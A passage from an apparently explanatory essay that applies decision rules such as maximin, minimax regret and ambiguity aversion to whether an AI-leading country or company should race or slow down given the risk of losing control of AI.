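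A leader can do the same with its fear of a rival. If it scores loss of control at 0 but a rival's safe win at −10,000, then at a hazard of 50% it should race even if there is only a 1% chance that its lead is short. Such large numbers need the same check as the original payoffs. A leader that scores loss of control at −10,000 is claiming that it would accept at most a 0.7% chance of losing control to turn a rival's safe win into its own. Some people would endorse that limit, but they should know that their score implies it.

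Bayesians point out, in reply to the complaint about invented numbers, that the leader can't avoid them by refusing to write them down. If it thinks the hazard is 20% and it races, it is acting as if the chance of a short lead were above 15%. It may as well state the number so that other people can challenge it.

The leader should state its numbers if it has them, but an observer can infer very little about them from its choice. Racing would make just as much sense for a leader that was almost certain of a long lead and put the hazard at 5%. The inference also works only if the leader was maximizing expected value. A leader that chose by maximin used no probabilities, so even if an observer found some that fit its choice, the fit would not be a reason to believe them.

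Often, though, the leader doesn't need an exact probability. Suppose it can only narrow the chance that its lead is too short for a six-month slowdown to between 30% and 50%. If the slowdown would remove all the danger, the leader should race at any hazard below 31% and slow at any hazard above 47%, whatever the exact chance within that range. If the slowdown would remove only half the danger, those limits rise to 47% and 64%. Between the limits, the expected value rule gives an answer only if the leader picks an exact probability that it can't justify. The leader could keep the whole range, as theories that use sets of probabilities allow, but it would then need another rule to choose between racing and slowing.

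## Maximin: why the verdict depends on which worst case is listed

A leader that cannot justify exact probabilities can choose without any. The best-known rule for doing so is maximin, under which it picks the option with the best worst-case payoff. In symbols, it chooses the option *c* that maximizes

min over all *s* of *w*(*c*, *s*)

Under maximin, the leader doesn't have to estimate the hazard or the chance that its lead is short. It doesn't need exact payoffs either, because only the ranking of outcomes affects the choice. People can disagree about whether a rival's safe win deserves 30 or 80, as long as they agree that it is better than losing control of AI and worse than winning late. The choice also doesn't depend on how finely the leader divides up the possibilities. Splitting short leads into theft and fast rival progress reversed the choice under equal weights, but it doesn't change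 the worst payoffs.

Maximin comes from game theory. John von Neumann developed it for two-player games in which whatever one player wins, the other loses. A player in such a game has good reason to plan for the worst, because the opponent is trying to bring it about. In *Statistical Decision Functions*, the statistician Abraham Wald proved theorems about these games and then applied them to decisions made from data. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Statistical game* describes the resulting set-up, in which the statistician plays against nature and nature's payoff is the statistician's loss. *The Mighty Maximin and worst-case analysis* explains that people who count losses instead of gains call the same rule minimax.

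An AI leader isn't playing against nature in this sense, because whether full speed is fatal doesn't depend on the leader's decision to race. The rival is a real opponent, but its interests aren't exactly opposed to the leader's, since both lose in state 4. So the leader needs some other reason to plan for the worst.

### Changing the list changes the choice

In the four-state example, maximin doesn't favor either racing or slowing, because the worst payoff for both is 0. Racing yields 0 in states 2 and 4, and slowing yields 0 in state 4. Small changes to the table can break the tie in favor of either option.

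| What the leader puts on its list | Worst payoff from racing | Worst payoff from slowing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four states | 0 | 0 | Tie |
| All four, with slowing in state 4 worth 5 | 0 | 5 | Slow |
| All four, with a rival's safe win worth −10 | 0 | −10 | Race |
| States 1, 2 and 3 only | 0 | 30 | Slow |
| Long or short lead, with a 20% hazard averaged in | 80 | 24 | Race |
| Full speed safe or fatal, with a long lead assumed | 0 | 90 | Slow |

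Slowing in state 4 scores 0 partly because the rival learns nothing from the leader's safety work. Suppose instead that copying this work gives the rival a one-in-six chance of avoiding disaster. A rival's safe win is worth 30, so slowing is worth 5 in state 4, and the leader should slow. A one-in-a-million chance would have the same effect, because any payoff above 0 breaks the tie.

Scoring a rival's safe win at −10 has the opposite effect. Being overtaken is now the worst outcome, and only a leader that slows can be overtaken, so the leader should race. Loss of control still scores 0, so this leader would rather see AI escape everyone's control than its rival win safely. It might believe this if it expected the rival to set up a permanent tyranny, but it should say so openly.

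The original tie comes from state 4, where the leader scores 0 whether it races or slows. If both options scored 50 there, slowing would score at least 30 in every state and racing could still score 0, so under maximin the leader should slow. Maximin therefore violates the sure-thing principle. The leader should also slow under maximin if it drops state 4 as too far-fetched.

With state 4 removed, the leader could do even better by choosing at random, which a statistical game allows. Racing with a probability of 37.5% and otherwise slowing would give it an average of at least 56 points in every state, compared with at least 30 if it simply slowed. Randomizing makes sense against an opponent who might guess a player's plan, but it is hard to imagine a government defending it as a way to decide what to do about AI.

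The verdict changes most when only one of the two unknowns is listed. Using the averages worked out earlier, a leader that worries about its lead but treats the hazard as a known 20% has a worst case of 80 from racing and 24 from slowing, so it should race. The same is true at almost any other hazard. At 99%, racing would be worth 1 point at worst and slowing 0.3, so the leader should still race, even though slowing would score 90 if the lead turned out to be long.

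A leader that worries about the danger and assumes its lead is long should slow, because racing could end at 0 and slowing scores 90 either way. It doesn't need much confidence in its lead. If it thought a short lead was 99% likely and averaged over the two lead lengths, slowing would still score 0.9 at worst, against 0 for racing.

Both leaders could cite the precautionary principle, but the racing leader has the weaker list. It can't count on 80 points, because that figure is an average and it will actually get either 100 or 0. Averaging over a possible catastrophe would be reasonable if the leader had a reliable figure for its probability, but it doesn't. The racing leader averages over the hazard and assumes the worst about its lead, when it should do the reverse, because it has better evidence about its lead. Researchers have years of test scores for estimating the lead, but little beyond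 expert judgement for estimating the hazard.

### Two ways to break the tie

Leximin, short for lexicographic maximin, is an extension of maximin for cases in which the worst payoffs are equal. The leader compares the second-worst payoffs, then the third-worst, and so on until one option comes out ahead. From worst to best, the payoffs in the original table are:

- Race: 0, 0, 100, 100
- Slow: 0, 30, 90, 90

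The second-worst payoff is 0 for racing and 30 for slowing, so the leader should slow. It should slow even if it thinks a rival's safe win is only slightly better than loss of control. If it scores both at 0, the second-worst payoffs are also equal, and it should race because the third-worst payoff is 100 for racing and 90 for slowing. The choice therefore depends on whether the leader prefers a rival's safe win to loss of control, as most people presumably would.

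The philosopher John Rawls favored a rule of this form for comparing societies, first by the position of the worst-off person and then, if there is a tie, by that of the second-worst-off. That is a weak argument for using the rule here. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* (1974), Rawls warned that maximin as a standard of fairness and maximin as a rule for uncertainty are "two very different things". The worst-off people in a society exist and have claims on everyone else, whereas only one of the leader's four states will turn out to be real.

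The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed looking at each option's best payoff as well as its worst. Sinn (1980) lists this optimism-pessimism index among the classical rules that need no probabilities. The leader chooses a weight α between 0 and 1 to express its pessimism:

score = α × worst payoff + (1 − α) × best payoff

This is maximin at α = 1 and maximax at α = 0. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* describes maximax as choosing the option with the best possible outcome.

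In the original table, racing scores 100(1 − α) and slowing scores 90(1 − α). The leader should race unless α is exactly 1, so even a leader that put 99% of the weight on the worst case would race. Both options can end at 0, so only the 10 points lost to delay separate them. The 90 points that slowing saves in state 2 don't change its score, because slowing already reaches 90 in state 1.

Ignoring everything between each option's best and worst payoffs is easier to defend if the leader knows nothing about which state is real, but an AI leader knows something about that. Arrow and Hurwicz, in *An optimality criterion for decision-making under ignorance*, tried to characterize complete ignorance, and under conditions like theirs a rule can depend only on those two payoffs.

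Under Hurwicz's rule, a higher α means more pessimism, but it doesn't always favor slowing. If slowing is worth 5 in state 4, the leader should slow when α is above two-thirds. If the leader assumes a long lead and treats only the danger as uncertain, it should slow when α is above 0.1. But if it treats only the lead as uncertain and averages in a 20% hazard, it should slow when α is *below* about 0.15. Slowing is the riskier choice in that case, because it could bring 90 points or 24, while racing brings 80.

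### Harsanyi's objection and Rawls's conditions

Any rule that uses no probabilities has trouble with disasters that are possible but very unlikely. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, imagines someone in New York who can take a tedious, badly paid job there or an excellent one in Chicago. Taking the Chicago job requires a flight, and the person could die in a crash. Death is worse than a poor job, so under maximin the person has to stay, however safe the plane and however good the job. Someone who lived by maximin couldn't cross a street or drive over a bridge either. According to Harsanyi, maximin and related rules were the prevailing view from the mid-1940s to the mid-1950s, and then theorists moved to expected value as they noticed paradoxes like these.

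An AI leader using maximin could make this mistake in either direction. If it is sure of a long lead and the hazard is one in a million, it would slow down, giving up 10 points to avoid an expected loss of 0.0001. If it lists only the possible lengths of its lead, and a short lead has a one-in-a-million chance, it would race, even though slowing is almost certainly better by 10 points when the hazard is 20%.

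A government considering a six-week slowdown is more likely to err by racing than by slowing. Published estimates put the American lead over China at several months, so a government that raced because its lead might be shorter than six weeks would behave much like Harsanyi's job seeker. Harsanyi's objection has less force against slowing for fear of losing control. Accident records show how safe flying is, but nobody has comparable evidence that full-speed AI development is safe.

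Rawls himself raises a similar difficulty in *A Theory of Justice* (revised edition, 1999). He compares an option that yields either 0 or *n* with one that yields either 1/*n* or 1. If *n* is a million, maximin favors the second option, which gives up a possible million to guarantee a millionth. Rawls accepts that this becomes irrational once *n* is large enough, but he replies that such cases don't arise when people choose the basic institutions of a society. An AI leader can't give the same reply, because in the four-state example a one-in-a-million chance that the rival benefits from copied safety work is enough to determine which option maximin selects.

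Rawls's broader answer is that maximin is "clearly" not suitable for most decisions. He defended it for an imaginary one, in which people choose principles of justice for their society without knowing what place they will have in it. He compared this to choosing a society in which an enemy will assign one's place. Borrowing from the economist William Fellner, he named three conditions that make maximin plausible:

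- The decision maker has no trustworthy probabilities.
- It cares little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The options it rejects could lead to outcomes that it can hardly accept.

An AI leader partly meets Rawls's condition that knowledge of likelihoods be impossible or "at best extremely insecure". Its knowledge of the hazard fits that description well, but its knowledge of the length of its lead fits less well. Rawls thinks people should be especially skeptical of probability calculations when a decision is fundamental and they must justify it to others, as with a decision that could lead to everyone losing control of AI.

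The condition about gains fails because the leader can guarantee only 0 in the four-state example, and everything it hopes for lies above that. A guarantee of 5 would hardly be better. If the leader lists only the case where it is ahead, racing appears to guarantee 80 and slowing could add at most 10, but that guarantee includes a 20% chance of losing control.

Racing and slowing can both end in loss of control, which is unacceptable, so rejecting either one does not leave the leader with a safe option.

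A leader with a secure lead fits Rawls's description much better. Slowing guarantees it 90 points, only 10 more are available, and racing might end in loss of control. Harsanyi would answer that maximin gives reasonable advice only when expected value gives much the same advice. An example that Rawls uses to explain the rule supports him. It has three options, which pay different amounts in three possible circumstances:

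| Option | Payoffs in the three circumstances | Average if all are equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| First | −$700, $800, $1,200 | $433 |
| Second | −$800, $700, $1,400 | $433 |
| Third | $500, $600, $800 | $633 |

Maximin selects the third option, which also has the highest average. Similarly, a leader with a secure lead should slow under either rule if the hazard is above 10%. The rules disagree only below 10%, so a leader needs a reliable estimate that the hazard is that low to justify racing.

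This argument for slowing assumes that the slowdown removes the danger. If the leader adds a state in which the slowdown fails, the payoff from slowing can be 0 even with a long lead, and maximin gives a tie again. Leximin still favors slowing, because the second-worst payoff is 90 for slowing and 0 for racing.

### Letting states belong to the list by degree

Because the verdict depends on which states are listed, the leader might prefer not to sort every state into possible or impossible. In November 2026, Dominitz and Manski, in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, proposed giving each state a degree of membership, μ(*s*), from 0 for impossible to 1 for fully on the list. They took the idea from fuzzy set theory, in which a thing can belong partly to a set. Unlike probabilities, degrees of membership don't have to add up to one, so a leader can take a short lead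 more seriously without taking a long lead less seriously.

They use these numbers as weights in three rules:

- **Weighted expected welfare:** choose the option with the highest sum of μ(*s*) × *w*(*c*, *s*).
- **Weighted maximin:** choose the option whose lowest value of μ(*s*) × *w*(*c*, *s*) is highest.
- **Weighted minimax regret:** multiply the regret in each state by μ(*s*), and choose the option whose largest result is smallest.

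They argue that a reasonable rule should pass three tests. It should never rank a dominated option above the one that dominates it. It should ignore payoffs in impossible states. And if it selects the option that is best in some state, raising that state's membership should not make it switch to an option that is worse in that state. Weighted expected welfare and weighted regret always pass all three tests. Weighted maximin respects dominance but can fail the other two.

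The failures are easy to produce with the list of long and short leads, where racing is worth 80 in both states and slowing is worth 90 with a long lead and 24 with a short one. Each cell below gives the score for racing, then the score for slowing. Lower regret scores are better.

| Membership of a long lead | Membership of a short lead | Weighted maximin | Weighted expected welfare | Weighted regret |
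|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Tie (0, 0) | Slow (80, 90) | Slow (10, 0) |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | Race (20, 12) | Race (60, 34.5) | Race (2.5, 28) |
| 0.25 | 1 | Slow (20, 22.5) | Race (100, 46.5) | Race (2.5, 56) |

If a short lead is impossible, slowing is better, by 90 to 80. But weighted maximin multiplies both payoffs in the impossible state by 0, so each option's worst case is 0 and the two options tie. Weighted maximin also switches from racing to slowing when the leader becomes more worried about a short lead and its membership rises from 0.5 to 1, even though slowing is the option that does badly if the lead is short.

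Dominitz and Manski mistakenly illustrate this kind of reversal with negative payoffs, where it can't happen because a higher membership makes a bad state look worse, as it should. The reversal can happen with positive payoffs, so their conclusion stands. Subtracting 100 from every payoff would repair both failures in the table, but that isn't reassuring, because adding or subtracting the same amount everywhere should not affect a choice.

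Weighted regret avoids the trouble because zero regret means the leader could not have done better. An impossible state adds no regret to either option. The option that is best in a state has no regret there, so raising the state's membership can count only against the alternatives. Weighted expected welfare also avoids it, because a higher membership adds most to the option that does best in that state. But dividing the memberships by their total turns them into probabilities, so a leader that uses this rule is maximizing expected value.

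The leader also has to allow for possibilities that nobody has thought of. Dominitz and Manski give an example from economics. In 2005, Cogley and Sargent modeled how the US Federal Reserve might have weighed three theories of inflation from 1960 onwards. Economists had not yet developed two of the theories in 1960, but Cogley and Sargent gave each a starting probability of 1%.

Dominitz and Manski would instead add a catch-all state with its own degree of membership, and set limits on how differently the options could turn out there. Suppose the leader lists long and short leads with full membership, so that slowing has a maximum regret of 56 and racing 10. It then adds a catch-all state with membership 0.8. Weighted regret favors slowing if, in that state, racing could turn out more than 70 points worse than slowing, and slowing could not turn out as much worse than racing. The leader would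 still have to choose the 0.8 and the 70 itself, and Dominitz and Manski have yet to study whether real decision makers can supply such numbers.

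## Minimax regret: comparing the two possible mistakes

Minimax regret also works without probabilities, but it judges an option against the best one available in each state, not by its worst payoff. Savage proposed it in 1951, three years before he published his axioms for expected value, in a review of Wald's *Statistical Decision Functions*. According to Giocoli (2011), in *From Wald to Savage*, Savage took the "loss" in Wald's theory to be the most that any act could earn in a state, minus what the chosen act earns there. This difference is now called regret:

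regret(*c*, *s*) = [max over all *d* of *w*(*d*, *s*)] − *w*(*c*, *s*)

The leader finds each option's largest regret and picks the option for which it is smallest.

Savage's example was the decision whether to carry an umbrella. Someone who carries one on a dry day has a small regret, and someone caught in the rain without one has a larger regret. Walking in the rain with an umbrella involves no regret, however unpleasant, because carrying it was the best choice.

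Manski uses "regret" to mean how far a choice falls short of the optimum, not an emotion. A leader that slows when full speed would have been safe has some regret, even if it never finds out. A leader that races into a loss of control has a great deal.

Savage defended minimax regret as a rule for groups. Following de Finetti, he thought an individual always has some beliefs about how likely each state is, and so doesn't need the rule. But a group that must act together may have no shared beliefs and no good reason to favor one member's over another's. This defense fits an AI leader well, because the leader is a company or a government. Two advisers can agree on a table of regrets even if one puts the chance of a short lead at 2% and the other at 98%, as long as they agree on the payoffs.

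### The regret table

| State | Lead | Full speed is | Best payoff | Regret from racing | Regret from slowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Long | Safe | 100 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | Long | Fatal | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| 3 | Short | Safe | 100 | 0 | 70 |
| 4 | Short | Fatal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Largest regret | | | | 90 | 70 |

The leader's maximum regret is 90 points if it races, from losing control of AI when it had time to prevent this, and 70 points if it slows, from handing a safe win to its rival. The leader should therefore slow, because that option has the lower maximum regret.

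State 4 caused the tie under maximin, but it has no influence here because both options have zero regret in it. The one-in-a-million chance of a benefit from copied safety work, which decided the choice under maximin, would add only 0.00003 to racing's regret.

The rule depends on the size of the payoffs. If a rival's safe win is worth *v*, the largest regret from slowing is 100 − *v*, so the leader should slow only if *v* is above 10. This threshold equals the payoff lost by delaying. If slowing with a long lead scored 60 instead of 90, the leader should slow only if a rival's safe win were worth more than 40.

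The choice also depends on how the leader handles the possibility that its slowdown fails. If it averages over success and failure, and safety work succeeds half the time, slowing is worth 45 in state 2. Racing's largest regret then falls to 45, and the leader should race. Under this method, it should slow only if the chance of success is above 78%. But if the leader lists success and failure as separate states, racing has a regret of 90 when the safety work would have succeeded, and the leader should slow again. Listing them separately seems more reasonable when, as Gan points out, nobody has measured how much danger safety research removes.

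### Averaging over one unknown

The answer changes if the leader treats only its lead as unknown and averages a 20% hazard into the payoffs. With a long lead, racing yields 80 and slowing yields 90, so racing's largest regret is 10. With a short lead, racing yields 80 and slowing yields 24, so slowing's largest regret is 56. Minimax regret therefore favors racing.

The minimax regret choice depends on the hazard, whereas maximin favored racing on this list even at a hazard of 99%. At a hazard of *h*, racing's largest regret is 100*h* − 10 and slowing's is 70(1 − *h*), so the leader should slow once the hazard is above 47%. If the leader instead averages over its lead and treats the danger as unknown, it should slow unless the chance of a short lead is above 53%.

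Expected value gives the same thresholds if both possibilities for the unknown are equally likely. With only two options, minimax regret always selects the one that would have the higher expected value if the two worst mistakes were equally likely and nothing else could happen. In the four-state example, that means giving states 2 and 3 a probability of one half each.

Manski (2024), in *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo*, finds a similar match between minimax regret and expected value. A society knows how well people live under its present policy, on a scale from 0 to 1, but knows only what share of them would vote for an alternative. The alternative could always turn out worse, so under maximin the society keeps its present policy however the vote goes. Under minimax regret it switches if the share voting for the alternative exceeds the present level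 of welfare. It would make the same choice by maximizing expected value if it expected the alternative's welfare to lie at the midpoint of its possible range.

### How an option nobody takes can change the choice

The main objection to minimax regret is that adding an option can change how it ranks the existing ones. Suppose the leader could also strike at its rival's AI program. In state 3, this would remove a rival that was about to win and would be worth 125, while in every other state it would be worth 0. These numbers are contrived to make the problem easy to see.

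| State | Race | Slow | Strike | Regret from racing | Regret from slowing | Regret from striking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 0 | 90 | 0 | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 | 125 | 25 | 95 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Largest regret | | | | 90 | 95 | 100 |

Racing now has the smallest largest regret. The leader has switched from slowing to racing because of an option that it doesn't take.

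In state 3, racing is still 70 points better than slowing. But the strike raises the best possible payoff there from 100 to 125, which adds 25 to the regret of both racing and slowing. Nothing changes in state 2. The rule therefore compares racing's regret of 90 in state 2 with slowing's regret of 95 in state 3, although 25 of those 95 points don't depend on whether the leader races or slows.

Decision theorists call this menu dependence, and it leaves the rule open to manipulation. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) proves that if an option is best in at least one state, someone can make it the minimax regret choice by adding a suitable new option. Racing and slowing both meet this condition. If a rival's safe win were worth only 5, the leader would race, because racing's largest regret would be 90, compared with 95 for slowing. Adding a treaty option worth 100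 in state 2 and nothing in any other state would raise racing's largest regret to 100, so the leader would slow instead.

Comparing the options in pairs doesn't help, because the results form a cycle. Slowing beats racing, with a maximum regret of 70 against 90. Racing beats striking, with 25 against 100, and striking beats slowing, with 90 against 95. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) makes the general point that no single ranking of options can describe how someone who minimizes regret chooses.

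### What each rule gives up

Every rule that needs no probabilities has a fault of some kind. Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, compared such rules by the axioms they satisfy. One is symmetry, which requires a rule to treat all states alike. TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) list several others, including three that matter here:

- **Column duplication:** listing a state twice should not change the choice.
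- **Bonus invariance:** adding the same amount to every option's payoff in one state should not change the choice.
- **Row adjunction:** adding an option should not change how the existing options compare.

| Rule | Axiom it violates | Violation in the leader's problem |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | Column duplication | Splitting short leads into theft and fast rival progress changes the choice from slowing to racing |
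| Maximin | Bonus invariance | Raising both payoffs in state 4 to 50 turns a tie into a choice to slow |
| Hurwicz's rule | Bonus invariance | The same change makes a leader with α above 0.25 slow instead of race |
| Minimax regret | Row adjunction | Adding the strike changes the choice from slowing to racing |

No rule can satisfy all of these axioms, as an example with two states shows. Suppose one option gives 10 in the first state and 0 in the second, and another gives 4 and 6. Adding 4 to both payoffs in the second state changes the options to 10 and 4, and 4 and 10. These are mirror images, so they are equally good by symmetry, and the original options were equally good by bonus invariance. The same argument applies to any two options with equal totals, which amounts to giving the states equal weights. With more states, the argument also needs row adjunction. But equal weights violate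 column duplication.

A leader that maximizes expected value with its own probabilities gives up the symmetry axiom, which seems the easiest to do without because the leader has some evidence about which states are likelier. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013) reports a proof by the economist Jörg Stoye that symmetry also distinguishes plain minimax regret from a version that uses a range of probabilities. In that version, the leader calculates each option's expected regret under every probability in the range, then picks the option whose highest expected regret is lowest.

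This helps the leader from the section on expected value that could put the chance of a short lead only between 30% and 50%, and so had no clear answer at hazards between 31% and 47%. Racing causes regret only in state 2, and its expected regret is highest if the chance of a short lead is 30%:

0.7 × *h* × 90 = 63*h*

Slowing causes regret in states 1 and 3, and its expected regret is highest if the chance is 50%:

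(1 − *h*) × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 70) = 40(1 − *h*)

These are equal at a hazard of about 39%, so the leader should race below that figure and slow above it.

Stoye also identified a weaker form of row adjunction that minimax regret does satisfy. Under this condition, adding an option that is not strictly best in any state can't affect the choice between the others. For example, adding a strike worth 99 in state 3 would leave every regret in the original table unchanged. *Maximin Safety* (2015) notes that this rules out the decoy effect, in which people change their minds after seeing an option that is clearly inferior to one they already had.

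Menu dependence also disappears if the leader settles on a single probability for each state. The best payoff in each state doesn't depend on what the leader chooses, so minimizing expected regret then amounts to maximizing expected value. Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, treats menu dependence as a sign that someone is unsure of the probabilities.

### Manski's defense

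The statistician Herman Chernoff raised the objection about menus in 1954 and considered it very serious. Manski (2008), in *Partial Prescriptions for Decisions with Partial Knowledge*, replies that Chernoff never showed that menu dependence makes anyone worse off. A decision maker wants to do well in the choice it faces, and how it would have chosen from another list doesn't affect how well it does. On this view, a leader should include a strike on its rival when calculating its regrets if it is able to strike, and otherwise leave it out.

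Manski also questions whether cyclical preferences are always irrational. He imagines a farmer with three fields and two possible states, one good for corn and the other for soy. The right crop earns 2 per field, the wrong one loses 1, and an unplanted field earns nothing. The farmer can plant corn or soy in the first field, soy or nothing in the second, and corn or nothing in the third. Choosing corn over soy, soy over nothing and nothing over corn guarantees a total profit of 1, even though the choices look inconsistent. Consistently preferring corn to soy and soy to nothing would earn either 3 or 0, depending on the state.

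The farmer gains because the fields offset one another. The leader makes only one choice, so its circle brings no such benefit, but it does no harm either if the menu is fixed, which is where Manski's defense works best. In a real race, people argue about the menu. A government can debate for months whether it could sabotage a rival or negotiate a treaty, and an official who wants to race can keep a strike under discussion without expecting anyone to approve it. The leader should therefore calculate its regrets with and without any disputed option. If minimax regret favors racing only when the strike is included, the argument for racing depends on an option the leader may not have.

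The defense also weakens the case for minimax regret. Manski thinks everyone should accept only one requirement in a problem without probabilities, which is to avoid dominated options. He considers any undominated choice rational and presents minimax regret as one reasonable rule among several. Neither racing nor slowing is dominated in the four-state example, so he wouldn't call a leader irrational for racing.

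### Choosing at random and spreading the risk

The leader can reduce its largest regret, at least on average, by choosing at random. If it races with probability *p*, its average regret is 90*p* in state 2 and 70(1 − *p*) in state 3. The larger of these is smallest when they are equal:

*p* = 70 / (70 + 90) = 7/16

The leader's largest average regret is then 39.4, compared with 70 if it simply slows. Guggenberger and Huang (2025), in *On the numerical approximation of minimax regret rules via fictitious play*, model such problems as games against nature, which chooses the state to maximize regret. In the leader's game, nature's best strategy is to pick state 2 with probability 7/16 and state 3 with probability 9/16, which gives racing and slowing the same average regret.

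The regret of 39.4 is an average, and no single outcome produces it. After the draw, the leader either races, with a possible regret of 90, or slows, with a possible regret of 70.

In medicine, the same arithmetic can actually reduce the loss. Suppose a new treatment might be as much as 70 points better than the old one or as much as 90 points worse. Manski shows that a health planner who minimizes maximum regret would give the new treatment to 7/16 of the patients and the old one to the rest. If the new treatment is 90 points worse, the group as a whole does lose an average of 39.4 points per patient. Manski compares this to not putting all one's eggs in one basket.

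An AI leader can't spread its risk between racing and slowing. A government could tell some companies to race and others to slow, but if full speed is fatal, one racing company is enough to lose control for everybody. Developing at half speed is a separate option with its own payoffs, not a way to spread the risk, and it might be both too fast to be safe and too slow to stay ahead.

Testing is a better way to limit regret. When a decision depends on a test, the expected regret in each state is the chance of choosing wrongly multiplied by the loss from that mistake. Manski argues that medical trials should judge errors this way, because the usual limits, such as a 5% chance of wrongly adopting a new treatment, don't account for how much harm each error does. The imperfect test for danger in the section on expected value never gives a false alarm but misses half of the real dangers. A leader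 that slows after an alarm and otherwise races has an expected regret of 0.5 × 90 = 45 in state 2 and none in the other states. Its largest expected regret is therefore 45, compared with 70 if it always slows, provided that the test itself causes no delay.

### Regret in climate policy

Economists have applied minimax regret to climate change, which also involves disagreement about models and a choice between acting too little and too much. Manski, Sanstad and DeCanio used it in 2021 to choose a policy when several climate models might each be correct. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (Rennels, Errickson and colleagues, July 2026), a much larger study, built 100 model structures by combining five projections of population, growth and emissions, two climate models, two estimates of the cost of cutting emissions, and five estimates of the damage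 from warming.

For each structure, they found the emissions policy that would be best if that structure were correct. They then calculated the regret of each of the 100 policies in each of the 100 structures, a total of 10,000 combinations.

The policy that minimizes the largest regret cuts net carbon dioxide emissions to zero by 2050, sooner than about 80% of the candidate policies. Under this policy, peak warming averages 2.2°C and never exceeds 2.6°C in any structure, compared with an average of 2.6°C and a maximum of 5°C across all 10,000 combinations. These figures are averaged over the uncertain numbers within each structure.

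Rapid cuts do better because emitting too much carbon is a much worse mistake than emitting too little. An excess of about 500 billion tonnes causes about four times as much regret on average as a shortfall of the same size, and the largest regret is about 15 times as high. The highest regrets occur in model structures where warming permanently slows economic growth.

Rennels and colleagues also gave all 100 structures equal weight and found the policy with the highest average welfare, which reaches zero nearly 30 years later. Some of that gap may arise because this policy wasn't one of the original 100 candidates. Among those 100, the policy with the smallest *average* regret also reaches zero in 2050. Minimizing average regret is mathematically the same as maximizing average welfare, so minimax regret and maximizing average welfare set the same date when they choose from the same list.

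The study is more useful to an AI leader as a method than as a precedent for caution. It includes five estimates of the damage from warming but only two of the cost of cutting emissions, both based on the same earlier model. Adding a state can raise an option's largest regret but never lower it, so listing more dangers for one option tends to favor the other. An AI leader that lists ten ways to be overtaken and one way to lose control is likely to bias the comparison toward racing.

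Menu dependence matters less in the climate study. Rennels and colleagues compare each policy with the best emissions path they could find for each structure, so adding another path should not raise the standard. An AI leader has no complete range of options, and someone could always think of a new one.

The biggest difference is that the study has a single planner who sets emissions for the whole world. Cutting them too fast wastes money, but no rival gains a permanent advantage from it. The climate study therefore has nothing like state 3, where a leader that slows has its largest regret. The AI leader's two worst mistakes have regrets of 90 and 70 points, and a modest change in the payoffs can reverse which is worse.

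## Ambiguity aversion: doubt about the lead favours racing, doubt about the hazard favours slowing

Stoye's version of minimax regret lets a leader use a range of probabilities when it can't justify a single one. An older and better-known family of rules also uses ranges, but is based on expected payoffs instead of regrets. Economists developed it to account for ambiguity aversion, a preference for known probabilities over unknown ones. In the four-state example, this preference can favor racing if the leader is less sure about its lead, or slowing if it is less sure about the hazard.

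### Ellsberg's urns

The RAND analyst Daniel Ellsberg gave the classic evidence in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. A second holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Drawing a ball of the winning colour earns $100. Most of the people Ellsberg asked preferred the first urn both when the winning colour was red and when it was black.

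No probabilities fit both choices. Someone who prefers the first urn when betting on red must think the second has less than a 50% chance of producing a red ball. If they also prefer the first urn when betting on black, they must think the second has less than a 50% chance of producing a black ball. But the two chances have to add up to 100%.

In another version, with a single urn, most people's choices violate Savage's sure-thing principle. The urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on red than on black. But if yellow also wins in both bets, most prefer "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". In each case they choose the bet whose chance of winning they know, which is one third for red and two thirds for "black or yellow". Under the sure-thing principle, adding the same prize for yellow to both bets should not change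 which one they prefer.

Ellsberg tried the bets on leading decision theorists and gave them time to reconsider. Several, including Savage, kept their choices even after seeing that they conflicted with the axioms. A minority preferred the unknown urn, which Ellsberg considered just as reasonable.

Later experiments suggest that ambiguity aversion is less universal than its fame implies. In *How Much Ambiguity Aversion?*, Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve found that it played only a secondary role in their experiment, and they note that some studies find people seeking ambiguity when they face losses. A leader could describe the same race as a chance to gain the benefits of AI or as a risk of losing its position, so its attitude to ambiguity might depend on which description it uses.

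### The lowest expected payoff

The best-known rule for ambiguity aversion comes from Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin expected utility* (1989). The decision maker starts with a set *K* of probabilities that it considers possible. It works out each option's expected payoff under every member of the set, and scores the option by the lowest result:

score(*c*) = min over all *p* in *K* of Σ *p*(*s*) × *w*(*c*, *s*)

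If the second urn could hold anywhere from 30 to 70 red balls, a bet on either color is worth at least $30, compared with $50 for the first urn, which explains the choices Ellsberg observed. If *K* contains a single probability for each state, the rule maximizes expected value, and if it contains every possible probability, the rule is plain maximin.

The AI leader's choice depends on two probabilities, the hazard and the chance that its lead is short. The table shows what happens when the leader can give only a range for one or both. As before, the two unknowns are independent and a slowdown that fits within the lead removes all the danger.

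| Chance of a short lead | Hazard | Lowest expected payoff from racing | Lowest expected payoff from slowing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 50% | 20% | 80 | 57 | Race |
| 10% | 10% to 60% | 40 | 82.2 | Slow |
| 10% to 50% | 10% to 60% | 40 | 51 | Slow |
| 10% to 80% | 10% to 60% | 40 | 27.6 | Race |

Doubt about the lead lowers the value of slowing but not of racing. At a hazard of 20%, each 10-percentage-point rise in the chance of a short lead lowers the value of slowing by 6.6 points. Doubt about the hazard mostly lowers the value of racing. If the chance of a short lead is 10%, each 10-percentage-point rise in the hazard lowers the value of racing by 10 points but the value of slowing by only 0.3, because the slowdown nearly always prevents the disaster.

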